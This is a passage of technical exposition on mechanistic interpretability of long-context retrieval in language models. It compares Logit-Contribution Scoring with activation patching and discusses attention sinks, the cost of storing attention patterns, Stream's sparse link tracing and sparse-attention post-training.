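Gema and colleagues scored heads on texts of only 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, so their results don't show whether the same heads find a fact among 100,000 tokens, where far more text competes for attention. They also computed the score only from successful answers, and Qwen3-8B started with a ROUGE-L of just 0.401, so the ranking does little to explain why retrieval often fails.

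Like direct logit attribution, the score measures only a head's direct effect on the logits and misses its indirect effects. Activation patching includes both. Gema and colleagues patched one head at a time from a run with the needle into a run with the needle removed or scrambled, and measured how far this moved the logit difference between the right answer and its strongest rival. Of the top ten heads by this measure, only two in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in the top ten by Logit-Contribution Scoring.

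Both methods found most of their top heads in late layers, so they agree more on the general location than on the individual heads. Redundancy between heads could explain part of the disagreement, and Gema and colleagues treat their top heads as important collectively.

Gemma-3-27B is a clearer exception. Removing 20 heads chosen by attention alone reduced ROUGE-L to 0.118, while removing 20 chosen by Logit-Contribution Scoring left it at 0.369. Selecting by attention alone also worked better with 50 heads. To test whether the direct-path assumption was to blame, the researchers recalculated the score with the tuned lens, which corrects for the average change in directions between layers. This nearly closed the gap at 50 heads but made the choice of the first few heads worse. It remains unclear why attention is the better guide in this model.

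### Many small contributions

In Gema and colleagues' illustration, each position outside the needle adds only about 0.02 to the logit of "Yuki", so removing any one of them would have no noticeable effect. Together, these positions add 58.3, more than 12 times as much as the needle.

The contrast leaves out almost all of this, which makes sense when one sentence contains the answer. But if a user asks whether a 200-page report is optimistic, no single sentence contains the answer, which may instead depend on many such small contributions added together. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that their score may miss heads that combine information from across the text.

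Large attention weights can also be misleading. A head with nothing relevant to read often puts most of its attention on the first token, called an attention sink. Wu and colleagues found that when models invented an answer instead of retrieving the needle, the retrieval heads attended mainly to this token. High attention there can therefore mean that a retrieval head is inactive. But such attention can't always be ignored, because Lv and colleagues found that some heads in GPT-2 small promote common words when they attend to the first token.

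A sink can also be measured in more than one way. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a published result in which adding a gate to the value vectors reduced the model's largest activation from 1,053 to 125 but left 29.7% of the attention on the first token. Someone who measured only the largest activation would conclude that the gate had nearly eliminated the sink.

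Punctuation marks also attract attention, and in some models they hold information that the answer depends on. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) trained three models to answer short logic questions and then set chosen activations to zero. In five of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, the activations at full stops and question marks were necessary and sufficient for good accuracy. This was true of only one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and of none in a Gemma model.

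Information from the needle can move to a later full stop or to the question before the answering head reads it. Logit-Contribution Scoring would then count the head's contribution as coming from the rest of the text, and subtract it.

### Matched prompts and longer answers

Matched prompts for activation patching are easy to write for a sentence about Mary and John, where one can change a name. They are harder to write for a long document, because the same fact may appear in several places and removing a passage shifts the position of everything after it.

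Even a single change has to target the step we want to study. In one BABILong story, Daniel picks up a football in the bedroom and goes to the kitchen, so the football is in the kitchen. If we change "kitchen" to "garden", patching will favour heads that carry the name of the final place. If we change the sentence where Daniel picks up the football, it will favour heads that track who is holding it. Each comparison is valid but covers only part of the task.

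Longer answers add another complication, because each token the model writes becomes part of the context for the next. If a name has two tokens, the model may need the document to choose the first but can often complete the name from the first token alone. Logit-Contribution Scoring gives both tokens equal weight. Before subtracting the rest of the text, a head that adds 6 to the first token's logit and 0 to the second's would get the same average as one that adds 3 to each. The first head may nevertheless do more to select the name.

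The NoLiMa answers are only two to five tokens long. In a summary of several hundred tokens, an early choice of words can change all the later ones, so adding up each head's contributions to the tokens the model wrote wouldn't show what the model would have written without that head.

### The cost of storing and patching

A full attention pattern contains a weight for every pair of positions, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the size of the pattern. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) calculates that one head's pattern for 100,000 tokens takes 20 GB at two bytes per weight. It gives a total of 3.84 TB for Gemma 3 4B, although 34 layers with eight heads each would take 5.44 TB at that rate.

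Logit-Contribution Scoring avoids most of this storage because it needs only the attention from the position where the model is generating the next token. Each head has one weight per earlier token, so storage grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Patching takes a lot of compute for a different reason. The number of runs grows with the number of prompts multiplied by the number of components (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). Testing each of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads on 100 prompts would take 115,200 patched runs, and testing them separately at each position would multiply this by the length of the text. Gema and colleagues estimate that patching took roughly 100 times as much compute as their own score, which is why they tried it on only two models.

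Researchers can estimate the effects from gradients instead. In *Query Circuits* (2025), finding the circuit for one prompt in GPT-2 Large took about five hours by patching each connection and under ten seconds with gradient methods. But *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies mistakes in balancing parentheses, reports that gradient methods didn't produce reasonably faithful circuits in preliminary tests.

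### Tracing a sparse set of links

Rosser and colleagues reduce the cost by keeping only the strongest attention links. Their algorithm, Stream, divides the text into blocks, typically of 32 tokens. For each block and each head, it looks for the k earlier blocks with the highest attention scores:

1. Divide the earlier text into k stretches.
2. Split each stretch in half and estimate the highest attention score in each half.
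3. Keep the best k halves, and repeat until each one is a single block.

The search discards half of the remaining text each round, so it never has to compute the full pattern. Rosser and colleagues then run the model with only the selected links and look for the smallest k at which it still produces the same two tokens in a row.

Stream removed 97% to 99% of the links in reasoning traces of up to 10,000 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and 90% to 96% in needle tests of up to 20,000 tokens with Gemma 3 1B. The links to the needle remained visible in the attention patterns examined.

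They also traced how the needle reached the output in a 1,000-token text. The model found the needle when each block could attend to six others, but not when it could attend to only three. The links present only with six suggested two routes, one through blocks just past the middle of the text, near the needle, and one through the last few blocks. If so, some of the information reached the output through other positions, and a contrast between the needle and the rest of the text would miss it.

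Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims about these routes. Stream selects links by attention score, so it can keep a link even if the head writes nothing relevant through it, and it leaves out the MLPs. Preserving two tokens is also a weak test for a long answer, although the model usually reproduced the rest when those two were preserved. At some settings, pruning itself made the model miss needles near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens. The method is meant for contexts of up to a million tokens, but the longest text in these experiments had 20,000.

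Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead change the model so that it uses fewer links. They give every attention link a gate that can close it completely, then continue training with a penalty on the number of open gates. The penalty becomes stronger as long as the model still predicts text about as well as before.

After this training, GPT-2 small used 0.22% of its possible links, or fewer than ten per head in a 64-token text, and OLMo-7B used 0.44%. The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo. On a letter-copying task, nine heads instead of 61 were enough to explain 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer. Across the tasks, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer links.

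*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the need to fine-tune the model as this approach's main limitation. Fine-tuning also changes what the circuit explains. If the original GPT-2 spreads a task over 61 heads and the fine-tuned one uses nine, those nine show how the task can be done, but not how the original does it. The training texts were only 64 tokens long for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, so the smaller circuits are not evidence that equally simple ones would be enough for 100,000-token documents.
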